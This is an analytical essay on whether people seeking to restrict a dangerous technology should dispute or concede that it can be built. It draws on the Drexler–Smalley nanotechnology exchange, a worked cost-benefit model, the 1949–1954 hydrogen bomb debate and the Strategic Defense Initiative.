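# Should Advocates of Restricting a Dangerous Technology Dispute or Concede That It Can Be Built?

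## The choice and its logic

People who want to restrict a dangerous technology often have to make their case before anyone has built it, so they must decide what to say about whether it can be built. They may tell the public that it will never work, or grant that it will and argue about who should control it. Their choice changes what else they have to prove. Advocates faced this choice over the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and have since faced it over missile defence, nanotechnology, human cloning, autonomous weapons, bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, and artificial intelligence.

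A dispute about nanotechnology between 2001 and 2003 illustrates the choice unusually clearly. K. Eric Drexler had proposed "molecular assemblers", devices that would build objects by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision, and had warned that self-replicating assemblers could threaten life on Earth. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought such devices were impossible and wanted worried schoolchildren to be told so. In their exchange of letters, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (introduced by Baum, 2003), Smalley promised that there would be "no such monster as the self-replicating mechanical nanobot". Drexler had already objected to that kind of reassurance in an open letter in April 2003, writing that "false claims of impossibility will inevitably fail".

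Neither man wanted a ban. Both favoured more research but disagreed about what it could lead to. The best-known call to stop came from Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) assumed the technology would work and asked for "relinquishment", a deliberate decision not to develop a technology or pursue the knowledge behind it. So a person's view on feasibility does not settle their view on restriction.

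An advocate of restriction has three options:

- **Disputing feasibility** is arguing for restriction, partly or wholly, on the ground that nobody can build the technology or that it will not work as claimed.
- **Conceding feasibility** is granting that people can build it, as a belief or for the sake of argument, and arguing about whether and how to restrict it.
- **Arguing in the alternative** is saying that the technology will probably not work and that governments should restrict it even if it does. Lawyers do this routinely, as when a defendant denies having signed a contract and adds that the contract would be void anyway.

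### What "feasible" can mean

Much confusion in these disputes comes from the word "possible". The philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained in *If and Then* (2007) that talk about nanotechnology conflates physical possibility, which covers everything the laws of nature allow, with technical possibility, which covers what people can build. Technical possibility also covers two separate questions, whether engineers can build the thing within a stated time and whether it will perform well enough to do its job.

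The question of performance is easy to overlook because a working laboratory device seems to settle it. *Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011) discusses a "fertility chip" that counts sperm cells by the brief change in electrical resistance each one causes as it passes beneath a pair of electrodes. Its developers hoped that men would use it at home in place of repeated laboratory tests. No law of physics rules out the chip, and the developers had shown that it could tell different particles apart. The claim that it would measure sperm concentration and motility more reliably than a microscope went further, and the claim that men would use it properly and doctors would fit the results into their practice went further still. The paper treats claims about use separately from claims about technical feasibility, and both bear on whether a technology does its job.

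People often dispute feasibility in one sense while conceding it in another. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was denying that one method would work well enough, and he was right about that method, although the remark appears in most collections of failed predictions. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), from the physics blog Backreaction, points out that he was discussing reactions set off by the proton beam of a new accelerator, which was a hopelessly inefficient way to get energy.

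After the discovery of nuclear fission in late 1938, Niels Bohr and John Wheeler showed that the isotope responsible was uranium-235, which is rare in natural uranium. Bohr accepted the physics of a bomb but doubted that engineers could collect the material. In a lecture to Oxford physicists, the biographer Graham Farmelo recounted Bohr's view that the job would take the resources of a whole country, which Bohr dismissed as inconceivable. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, asked what would happen if someone did isolate the pure isotope, and within days they had written a memorandum explaining how a bomb could work. The United States later spent resources on roughly the scale Bohr had dismissed.

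The sense an advocate picks affects how long the argument can last. A sound argument from the laws of nature is permanent. An argument that engineers will not build the technology by 1950 has to be made again in 1950, and an argument from poor performance no longer holds once somebody fixes the shortcoming. Smalley had once remarked that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, and that those who call something impossible are probably wrong. Drexler quoted this back to him at the end of his open letter.

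### Danger from success and danger from reliance

Whether doubt about feasibility helps or hurts the case for restriction depends on how the technology would do its damage.

A hydrogen bomb destroys a city only if it explodes. This is an example of danger from success, which is harm that occurs only if the technology works. Anyone who convinces people that the bomb will not work also gives them less reason to fear it, and they may reasonably ask why a government should bother to restrict it.

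Danger from reliance is harm caused by people trusting or reacting to a technology that does not work as claimed. If the fertility chip miscounted, a man with a reassuring result might put off treatment for years. A government that trusted a leaky missile shield might take risks it would otherwise avoid, and a rival might build more missiles to overcome a defense that didn't work. In these cases the malfunction helps cause the harm, so evidence of malfunction can strengthen the case for restriction.

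A technology's faults create danger only if somebody relies on it anyway, and people can't rely on a machine that hasn't been built. Warnings about reliance therefore usually accompany doubts about how well a technology performs, and much less often doubts about whether it is physically possible. In the usual case, the device exists, people can buy or deploy it, and it does most of what its makers promised. Criticizing a faulty technology in public also creates a problem for the advocate, because the criticism partly remedies the reliance. If it convinced everyone, there would be little reliance left to restrict.

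### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on the distinction. All the numbers here are illustrative, and they measure harm and benefit in the same arbitrary units. Let p be the chance that the technology works, q the chance of catastrophe if it does, H the harm a catastrophe would cause, B the benefit that people forgo if a working technology is restricted, and K the fixed cost of restriction, such as inspectors, lost neighbouring research and political effort. Assume also that restriction prevents the harm completely. Restriction is then worth it if

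p·q·H > p·B + K

The left side is the expected harm that restriction prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit it sacrifices plus the cost of enforcing it. Society pays the enforcement cost whether or not the technology would have worked.

Take q = 0.1, H = 1,000, B = 40 and K = 20. If p is 0.5, restriction prevents an expected harm of 50 at an expected loss of 40, so it is worthwhile. If p is 0.1, it prevents 10 at a loss of 24, so it is not. Restriction is worthwhile only if p exceeds K / (q·H − B), which is 20/60, or one third. Two people who agree on every other number can therefore disagree about restriction because one gives the technology a 50% chance and the other gives it 10%.

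The probability p matters here only because restriction has a fixed cost, K. A low p shrinks the expected harm and the expected benefit in the same proportion, so if K were zero, p would drop out and the choice would depend only on whether q·H exceeds B. Lowering K from 20 to 2 lowers the threshold for p from one in three to one in thirty. Raising H to 1,000,000 while leaving K at 20 lowers it to about one in 5,000. An advocate facing a sceptical audience can therefore propose a restriction with a lower fixed cost, or show that the harm is larger than the audience supposes, instead of arguing about p.

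Advocates who argue in the alternative also need to explain why restriction would sacrifice little or why the catastrophe would be enormous. "It probably won't work, and restrict it anyway" is consistent, but it is bad advice with the original numbers and a p of 0.1.

Assuming that a ban prevents all the harm makes the case for restriction look stronger. Suppose instead that a ban stops only half the harm, because some builders ignore it, while law-abiding users still lose the whole benefit. At p = 1 the ban then prevents 50 at a cost of 60, and it also fails at lower values of p. On these numbers, a ban that removes the full benefit must prevent more than 60 per cent of the harm before it can be worth having at any p. If the builders who ignore the ban also deliver half the benefit, the ban can still be worth having, but the threshold for p rises from one third to two thirds. Advocates who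 concede feasibility therefore still have to show that restriction would work.

Now add danger from reliance. Let R be the harm that people suffer by relying on the technology if it does not work, and suppose that restriction prevents this as well. The expected harm from reliance is (1 − p)·R, which grows as p falls, and the condition becomes

p·q·H + (1 − p)·R > p·B + K

With R = 80, restriction becomes worthwhile at p = 0.1, because it prevents harm of 10 + 72 = 82 at a cost of 24. The margin in its favour is 58, compared with 50 at p = 0.5, so a critic who lowers the audience's estimate of p strengthens the case for restriction. This happens whenever R exceeds q·H − B, which is 60 here. For a technology like the fertility chip, whose success would not risk a catastrophe, q is zero and the original rule reverses, so restriction is worthwhile only if the technology probably does not work.

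| Source of danger | p = 0.5: harm prevented against cost | p = 0.1: harm prevented against cost | Restriction is worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50 against 40 | 10 against 24 | if p is above 1/3 |
| Success and reliance | 90 against 40 | 82 against 24 | at every p |
| Reliance only | 40 against 40 | 72 against 24 | if p is below 1/2 |

The inequality describes a ban on something that others would pay for. If a government is instead deciding whether to fund the technology itself, stopping also saves the cost of development, even if the project would have failed. A saving of 30 would make stopping the better choice at every value of p in the first row of the table. Opponents of a government programme can therefore call it unworkable and still have a case for stopping it, while opponents of a private one often cannot.

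### What advocates believe and what they say

So far p has been someone's honest estimate, but in public debate people have reasons to overstate or understate it. Lucivero and her colleagues observe that promoters often claim a technology is feasible to attract support and funding, and they advise asking who is speaking, to what audience and with what aim. It is fair to ask the same of a technology's opponents, though the answers do not settle whether a claim is true. Baum reports that Smalley believed talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for the field, so his disbelief in assemblers was convenient for him. He also gave detailed chemical reasons for it, which can be judged separately from his motives.

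Rutherford may have publicly denied something he believed was possible. The historian John Jenkin, quoted on Backreaction, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might unlock nuclear energy and that his later denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon. Farmelo instead describes Rutherford as a plain sceptic who twice publicly dismissed the atomic bombs of H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* and stayed doubtful for some twenty years. That record fits sincere doubt rather well, since it began well before the discovery of the neutron in 1932, but the early statements cannot refute Jenkin's claim about the later ones. The moonshine remark is weak evidence for either view, because it was true of proton beams whatever Rutherford privately thought about neutrons.

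If Jenkin is right, Rutherford was using denial as a substitute for restriction. No law or treaty was available, and he lost nothing by discouraging other physicists. Denial may make people less likely to try to build a technology, which is a reason to dispute the feasibility of one that is dangerous only if it works. The inequality leaves this reason out. But the denial has to convince the people best able to tell that it is wrong. A reader commenting on the Backreaction post, citing Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, recalls that the moonshine remark bothered the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of a neutron chain reaction later that year.

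The temptation to exaggerate is at least as strong. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind" in which scientists who want media coverage feel pushed to offer scary scenarios and not mention their doubts. In a passage quoted in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change* (Curry, 2011), he said that each scientist has to find a balance "between being effective and being honest", and that he hoped this meant being both. In Stanford University's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* (2001), he asks whether a "scientific advocate" is a contradiction in terms, and says that twenty years earlier the answer would have been a resounding yes.

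In most cases, advocates may choose which of their beliefs to stress, and they may argue from a premise they doubt if they label it as an assumption. A strategy that requires them to misreport their own estimate needs a defence beyond the case for restriction. This applies to conceding as much as to disputing. On the numbers above, someone who privately puts p at 0.1 but says "this is coming" to win a ban has persuaded the public to accept a burden of 24 to prevent a harm of 10. If someone who puts p at 0.5 says "this will never work", they have talked the public out of a restriction worth having, unless the denial itself holds the technology back. Either misreport might still be justified, but its defender would have to show that it achieves something the true estimate could not, and to account for the damage done if it is found out, part of which falls on whoever gives the next warning.

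## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1954

In October 1949 the scientists who advised the United States government on atomic weapons reported that a hydrogen bomb would probably work, but recommended against building one. The weapon, which physicists called the Super, would use an ordinary fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap and a designer could keep adding it, so the only limit on the explosion was the size of bomb that an aircraft or ship could carry.

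The Soviet Union exploded its first fission bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller, a physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", since the war, wanted to respond with an all-out programme to build it, as did Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

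Oppenheimer and another member, Enrico Fermi, had already considered the question on an earlier panel. According to *In Any Light*, by the historians Galison and Bernstein (1989), that panel told the Secretary of War in August 1945 that the technical prospects for the Super were "quite favorable", and a month later it advised against building the weapon. Arthur Compton, who also sat on the panel, explained that its members would rather lose a war than win one through the human disaster the bomb would cause. The panel conceded outright that the Super was feasible while asking for what Joy would later call relinquishment.

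### The report, part by part

In Part I of its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) asked for more nuclear weapons. It wanted more fissionable material, atomic bombs suited to the battlefield and a new source of neutrons. It also strongly favoured the booster, a fission bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to increase its efficiency. So the members did not object to nuclear weapons in general, or even to fusion research. But the majority asked that nobody treat the new neutron-producing reactors as a step towards the Super. The Super would need those reactors to make tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that ignites more easily than deuterium.

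Part II describes the Super and explains why nobody could yet say whether it would work. Theorists were very unsure how the materials would behave at such temperatures and pressures, and only a full test could settle the matter. The country might need many tests to find a workable model, or to establish beyond reasonable doubt that there wasn't one. Still, the committee believed that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. It could not tell whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs.

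None of them would endorse a high-priority programme. They wrote that their reasons stemmed "in large part from the technical nature of the super". As they described it, that nature included the lack of any limit on the weapon's power, though the phrase alone sounds like a complaint that it might fail. They concluded from this lack of a limit that using the Super would carry the policy of exterminating civilians much further than the atomic bomb had.

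In Part III, the members all said that they hoped to avoid the weapon and that an all-out effort to develop it would be wrong "at the present moment". Most wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally, while the others wanted renunciation to depend on the Soviet response. The members also recommended a public statement explaining, among other things, that nobody could explore the weapon without developing and test-firing it.

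### Two arguments against the same bomb

James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote the majority annex, which Oppenheimer and four others also signed. They argued that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide", and that the United States should never produce it. They added that it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the weapon at all, or that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade.

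This was arguing in the alternative. It did not contradict Part II, since a chance somewhat better than even is far from certainty, but a president who read only the annex would have come away with a lower estimate than the committee had given. The main argument, about what the bomb would do if it worked, also did not depend on the doubt. The majority raised it when discussing the Soviet Union, to make the threat of a Soviet Super seem less pressing.

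In a separate annex, Fermi and Isidor Rabi expressed no doubt about whether the weapon would work. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and said no ethical principle that respects individual human beings could justify its use, even against an enemy country. They wanted the president to say this publicly and to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop such weapons.

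They thought the pledge would not need inspectors because existing instruments would very probably detect another country's progress towards a test. This argument relied on the technical difficulty described in Part II. As Galison and Bernstein explain, the Soviet Union presumably could not produce a Super without testing it, so a country that cheated would probably be detected.

A better design could invalidate the majority's remark about uncertainty, but not an argument from principle. The pledge, however, made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint. Fermi himself went to work on the bomb after the president decided to pursue it.

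### Preventing a demonstration

The majority also wrote that mankind would be far better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon" until the climate of world opinion changed. People who argue about a dangerous technology usually treat feasibility as a fact to estimate before deciding what to do. The majority also treated it as something the United States could bring about a demonstration of, or delay. Until someone tested a Super, any government that wanted one had to risk a large sum on a project that might fail. A successful test would show every government at once that the weapon could be built.

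Under the committee's proposal, the government would have left a real uncertainty unresolved and publicly given its true reason for stopping. This would have required no pretence, unlike the deliberate denial that Jenkin suspected Rutherford of making.

There is some evidence that a demonstration would have helped the Soviet Union. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, points out that Soviet designers learned from the first big American test that a much better method existed, and may have got hints about the method from the test's fallout. He also reports that both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. American restraint might therefore have slowed the Soviet programme, but it probably would not have stopped it from starting. Oppenheimer had been more hopeful,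 telling the physicist Luis Alvarez over lunch during the October meeting that the Soviet Union would build the bomb if the United States did, but not otherwise.

Teller had rejected the whole approach in a 1945 letter to Fermi. He wrote that if the weapon was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years, and that international control would be more stable if everyone knew the full extent of the problem.

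### "The Russians may build it anyway"

Strauss put the race argument to Henry Smyth, a physicist who served with him on the commission, in three written questions. Smyth answered yes to the first two, which asked whether the Soviet Union was capable of building a Super and whether it might undertake one. The third asked whether the United States could then risk not having one. Smyth wrote "I don't know" and asked in return whether the country could risk an international situation for which it was partly responsible. Strauss labelled the page "oversimplification".

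This argument works even if the Super seemed unlikely to be feasible. If it was impossible, an American programme would waste money and scientific effort. If it was possible and only the Soviet Union had it, Teller thought, the American position would be "hopeless". Anyone who accepts those stakes will want a programme even if its chance of success is small, so the majority could not weaken the argument much by pointing out that success was uncertain. The same reasoning now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence and China.

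The committee's better reply was that a Soviet Super would not leave the United States helpless. The majority wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from developing the weapon, and that if Soviet forces used one, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi agreed about retaliation.

Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and one of the six who signed the majority annex, compared the Super with fission bombs in December. The area that a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. Few targets are that large, and he estimated that thirty fission bombs would probably be enough for any realistic one. Each Super would need as much fissionable material as four fission bombs, and making its tritium would occupy reactors that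 could otherwise produce material for four more. It would therefore use the resources of about eight fission bombs to destroy a target that would otherwise take thirty. After allowing for the additional time and effort, DuBridge estimated the Super's advantage at two or three to one.

These figures were a reply to a military argument, but many supporters of the Super cared more about its political effect. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told the committee that the bomb's chief value was psychological. The Joint Chiefs later said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States to lack it. DuBridge replied that the atomic bomb had not frightened the Soviet government into concessions, and that Americans had stayed calm after the Soviet test. Galison and Bernstein also find a gap in the committee's case. If fission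 bombs were an adequate reply to a Soviet Super, it is hard to see why Fermi and Rabi made renunciation conditional, and neither annex explains the disagreement.

Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, heard Oppenheimer's case in person and was unmoved. An associate recalled him asking how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example".

### Doubt as a reason for a programme

The commission accepted the committee's technical estimate. According to David Lilienthal's November memorandum, *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (1949), all five commissioners agreed that the Super had a better than even chance of working, would take at least three years, and could probably be tested definitively only by making a bomb. They still split three to two against going ahead, so their disagreement was not about feasibility.

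Gordon Dean and Smyth drew opposite conclusions from how little anyone knew about the hydrogen bomb. Dean, who wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly and build the bomb if that failed, thought it a mistake to renounce a weapon while "considerable precise knowledge" of it was lacking. Smyth, who voted against building it, observed that the government could reverse a "no" more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Teller, like Dean, saw uncertainty as a reason to find out. He had already told colleagues at Los Alamos that they must either develop the Super as soon as possible or be able to say with reasonable confidence that it was not feasible.

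Their view prevailed. President Truman referred the question to Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense. The Joint Chiefs estimated that developing a single weapon to determine feasibility would cost $100 million to $200 million, which they thought the country could easily afford. On 31 January 1950 the three men, Lilienthal reluctantly, recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, and Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting. His letter to Lilienthal that day directed the commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, according to the archive description *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). In public he announced only that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons" (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*,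 1950).

An order to determine whether the Super was feasible differed little from an order to build it, because the only way to find out was to build one and set it off. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, had said in 1945 that only building the thing would finally settle the question. He called "feasible" a "weasel word" because it covered everything from laboratory experiments to actual construction. He had no objection to building one for that purpose, and compared the Super to cancer, which people study without wanting to catch it.

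The officials who drafted the recommendation saw the difficulty. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategic review that Truman ordered on the same day, quotes their question of whether "a program directed toward determining feasibility" would prejudge more fundamental decisions. Acheson had wanted the recommendation to explicitly defer any decision on production, but gave way when Johnson objected. Less than six weeks later, Truman secretly approved preparations for production without waiting to learn whether the bomb would work. By then he knew that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union.

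Opponents who stress uncertainty about whether a weapon can be built therefore risk the reply that the government should fund research to find out. That reply later helped to sustain work on missile defence. The majority had tried to rule it out by objecting to any demonstration that the weapon was feasible. But this meant asking a frightened government to remain ignorant on purpose, which is harder to accept than a claim that the weapon is impossible.

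The public had little chance to consider the alternatives, since Truman had barred government scientists from discussing them. In a poll around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent favoured his decision and 18 per cent opposed it. By March, however, 68 per cent wanted to seek international control before proceeding, although most people expected the attempt to fail. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something fairly similar.

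### The design of 1951

During 1950 the Super came to look much less feasible. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the deuterium reaction would die out, and estimates of the tritium needed kept rising. Dean told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean forgoing a hundred or more fission bombs. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had publicly called the weapon immoral, agreed to consult on it after the Korean War began, but hoped it would prove scientifically impossible. Ulam recalled that Oppenheimer "seemed rather glad to learn of the difficulties".

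Around the end of the year a panel under Oppenheimer reported that the weapon was unlikely within five years and that Los Alamos should concentrate on fission bombs. The technical grounds were sound. Bethe later wrote that the calculations would have led nearly every scientist to give up. Strauss nevertheless complained that men who had first opposed the bomb for moral reasons were now seizing on scientific ones, and he told Dean that Oppenheimer was "sabotaging" the programme. Because Oppenheimer had opposed the weapon on principle, any bad news he reported about it now aroused suspicion.

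On 9 March 1951 Teller and Ulam issued a secret report proposing a different kind of hydrogen bomb. Earlier designs used the fission explosion to heat the fusion fuel, whereas the new one would use X-rays from the fission bomb to compress the fuel to a very high density. Within a few weeks, the hydrogen bomb had gone from an expensive and possibly unworkable idea to a practical project, and objections based on the old design no longer applied.

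| Date | Country | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May 1951 | United States | "George": an experiment that ignited a small amount of fusion fuel |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike": the first full test of the new design, at 10 megatons, in a device the size of a house |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | The first Soviet test with fusion reactions, at a few hundred kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo": 15 megatons, from a bomb that an aircraft could carry |
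| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb, at a few megatons |

### How Oppenheimer's position changed

Before the new design appeared, Oppenheimer had already changed his mind once. On 21 October 1949 he wrote to Conant that he was not sure "the miserable thing will work", or that anyone could deliver it except by ox cart, but that it would be folly to oppose exploring it. Nine days later he signed the majority annex opposing its development. He later credited Conant's firmness for the change, and no new technical finding explains it.

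In June 1951 Oppenheimer heard Teller present the new design at a conference in Princeton and, by Teller's account, warmly supported it. At the April 1954 hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance, he explained that scientists who find an idea "technically sweet" pursue it first, and leave the debate about its use until they have made it work. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), includes a similar remark from 16 April, that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

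Oppenheimer's accusers said that he had obstructed the bomb, so it mattered whether he had misled the government about its prospects. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), he pointed to the words "better than even chance" in the 1949 report and said that it therefore contained no statement that the weapon was unfeasible. He said the objection was "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". He had a strong motive to say this, but the text of the report supports him, except that the annex he signed did use doubt about feasibility as a supporting argument.

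If Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb did not rest on doubts that it could be built, it is puzzling that a better design should have weakened it. He conceded that he could only speculate about whether the committee would have taken the same view if it had known what was learned later about the technology. The race with the Soviet Union offers part of an explanation. Bethe had always said that he might work on the bomb if the Soviet Union seemed likely to get it, and a practical American design made a Soviet one more likely. Oppenheimer testified that the United States probably could not have stopped the Soviet Union, though he still thought that everyone would have been safer without the bomb.

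He also began arguing again before the design had succeeded. In 1952 he sat on a State Department panel that tried to prevent the Mike test. The panel reasoned that the hydrogen bomb could not be developed without testing, and that a ban might still be possible before the first explosion. This was the majority's earlier argument against a demonstration, and it still applied even though he expected the design to work. The panel found no support in Washington.

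### Did the committee misjudge the bomb?

Critics accused the committee of being falsely pessimistic about the bomb's technical prospects to strengthen what was really an ethical objection. York answered them in 1975, the year after the government declassified almost all of the report. Given the state of knowledge in 1949, he wrote, the five-year estimate "could hardly have been more positive". Later events support him, since the Mike test came three years after the report and the Bravo test less than four and a half, both within the five years the committee had estimated. But the design its members had in mind failed, and their forecast came true through an invention none of them had foreseen.

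People continued to disagree about how feasible the bomb had been. Bethe called the 1951 invention a matter of inspiration that nobody could have scheduled. Teller thought it had grown naturally out of earlier work, which implied that a larger effort would have produced it sooner. Galison and Bernstein note the irony that Teller played down his own genius, while his opponents stressed it because it cleared them of causing delay.

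York also asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead regardless. In the case he thought most probable, the Soviet Union would have had its first hydrogen bomb in 1957 or 1958, after a delayed American one. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet bomb would have arrived in 1955, as it actually did, and the United States would have matched it within months. In the meantime, the United States would have had the 500-kiloton fission bomb it tested in November 1952. York concluded that the prediction of disaster was "almost surely wrong", and that restraint would have created a small chance of an arms-control agreement. He made this conjecture knowing how the race had turned out, which Truman could not have known in January 1950. It also assumes that the United States would have kept improving its fission weapons and responded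 quickly to the Soviet test of 1953.

Galison and Bernstein find that most of the leading participants changed their positions over time, contrary to the familiar picture of two fixed camps. Teller was the most consistent. Fermi favoured work on the Super in 1944, opposed it in September 1945, urged it again in 1947, called it evil in 1949, and then helped with it. Ernest Lawrence opposed it in 1945 and campaigned for it four years later.

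Until 1951 these reversals followed political events more closely than technical ones. Scientists turned against the Super after Hiroshima, although they thought its prospects were good. Several returned to it in 1947, after negotiations on international control had failed, even though its design had run into problems. The Soviet test of 1949 then divided them, although it provided no new evidence about whether a hydrogen bomb would work.

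## The Strategic Defense Initiative and its successors

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The United States had deterred a Soviet nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, and Reagan wanted the country to shoot down the missiles instead. His administration called the programme the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and newspapers called it Star Wars. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, spoke of a "thoroughly reliable and total" defence.

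Opponents of SDI led with the claim that it would not work, which was itself a reason to stop because the government would pay for the shield. Hans Bethe, the physicist who had once hoped that the hydrogen bomb would prove impossible, said of the shield, "I don't think it can be done." The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, by contrast, had granted that it would probably work.

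### The technical case

In March 1984 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a Massachusetts group that supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, published a study by a panel that included Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had long worked on military research. In extracts printed in The New York Review of Books, the panel called a total defence "unattainable" if the Soviet Union exploited the weaknesses in the schemes proposed so far. Four of its members explained why to a wider audience that October in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (Bethe, Garwin and colleagues, 1984), which begins with how a missile flies.

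During a missile's boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, its rocket burns brightly and it still carries all its warheads, often as many as ten. It then releases them on separate paths along with decoys. A missile could release 100 empty balloons weighing 100 grams each and hide its warheads in identical ones, so an attack by all 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles could fill space with hundreds of thousands of objects. A defence of cities would therefore have to destroy most of the missiles during the boost phase. The curve of the Earth hides a rising missile from any site on the ground that the defenders could use, so they would have to attack it from space.

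A laser satellite in a low orbit passes close to a given point on the ground only about twice a day, so for each one within range of the missile fields, many others would be out of range. The four physicists assumed flawless mirrors ten metres across and 25-megawatt lasers, at a time when the Pentagon hoped to demonstrate two megawatts by 1987. On those assumptions, 300 satellites could destroy the 1,400 missiles.

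The alternative was to keep the lasers on the ground and bounce their beams off mirrors in orbit. Destroying one missile would take about 160 megajoules, and destroying all of them would take roughly 225,000 megajoules. The lasers would turn only 6 per cent of their electricity into light, and clouds, air and mirrors would waste some nine-tenths of that light. To deliver the energy within 100 seconds, the United States would need more than 300 large power stations, equal to over 60 per cent of its generating capacity. The stations alone would cost more than $100 billion.

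These figures assumed that the Soviet Union did nothing in response, but it had many options. Consultants to the government's study team, led by James Fletcher, found that a missile could finish burning and release its warheads within 60 seconds with a loss of at most 20 per cent of its payload. Soviet engineers could also build fake silos, launch boosters without warheads, or attack the satellites. A one-ounce pellet meeting a satellite head-on would pierce 15 centimetres of steel. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, had told Congress that an attacker could overcome any defence with more missiles and "decoys, decoys, decoys, decoys".

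The physicists mostly granted that the shield's parts were physically possible, but disputed whether it would perform well enough. Their objection was hard to answer with better engineering, because Soviet designers could respond to a better laser by changing the missile. But the objection applied fully only to the total defence that Reagan and Weinberger had promised.

Supporters were unimpressed. In Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars*, the retired general Daniel Graham dismissed the critics as "those Charles River boys who say it can't be done". Robert Jastrow, an astrophysicist who had founded a NASA research institute, replied more substantially in *Commentary* in December 1984. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)* (2025), a folder from a White House aide's files, contains his article and the letters it provoked. Jastrow pointed out that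 no single layer of the defence had to be perfect, because three layers that each stop 80 per cent of the warheads that reach them would together stop 99.2 per cent. Of the 9,000 Soviet warheads, 72 would get through.

His calculation assumes that the later layers work equally well however badly the first one does, and the critics denied this. If the first layer stopped only 20 per cent of the warheads, for example, and the large number of objects that got through reduced the other two layers to 50 per cent each, 1,800 warheads would arrive. The Union's panel estimated that 5 per cent of the Soviet warheads, or 450, could immediately kill up to half of the urban population.

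### How many satellites?

The Union's first report had put the number of laser satellites much higher than 300. Jastrow compared the Union's successive estimates with those of other analysts and put the cost of each satellite at a billion dollars or more.

| Who made the estimate | Laser satellites needed | Cost at $1 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| Union of Concerned Scientists, March 1984 | 2,400 | $2.4 trillion |
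| The Union, in testimony to Congress | 800 | $800 billion |
| The Union, in later publications | 300 | $300 billion |
| Jastrow, using a map and a sheet of celluloid | 200 | $200 billion |
| Ashton Carter, for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment | 160 | $160 billion |
| Livermore weapons laboratory, as reported by Jastrow | 90 | $90 billion |

The panel had first calculated as if all the Soviet missiles stood in one place, when they were spread along an arc of 5,000 miles. Correcting this brought the number of satellites needed down to 800. The panel then accounted for the fact that a satellite close to its target can destroy it faster and move on to the next, which brought the number down to 300. Jastrow said the Union had exaggerated by a factor of about 25. That is right if the true number was 90, but the Union's first figure was eight times its own final figure.

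The Union also withdrew its estimate that a satellite carrying a particle-beam weapon would weigh 40,000 tons. Jastrow said the correct weight was 25 tons, 1/1,600 of that estimate. The Union replied that 25 tons covered only the accelerator and left out the far heavier magnets needed to widen and aim the beam.

In a letter to *Commentary* in March 1985, Bethe, Garwin and four colleagues said that they had publicly corrected both errors within five weeks, and that the errors had "hardly any bearing" on their overall assessment. They added that there was no right number of satellites, because the number depended on the performance of lasers that did not exist, and that a small fleet would be easier to attack than a large one. This is a fair defence of their reasoning, since the arguments about decoys and vulnerability did not depend on a particular number, but it is less convincing as a defence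 of how they had presented the case. The need for "thousands" of battle stations was the first finding in the report's overview, and months later the magazine *Science 84* was still printing the figure of 2,400.
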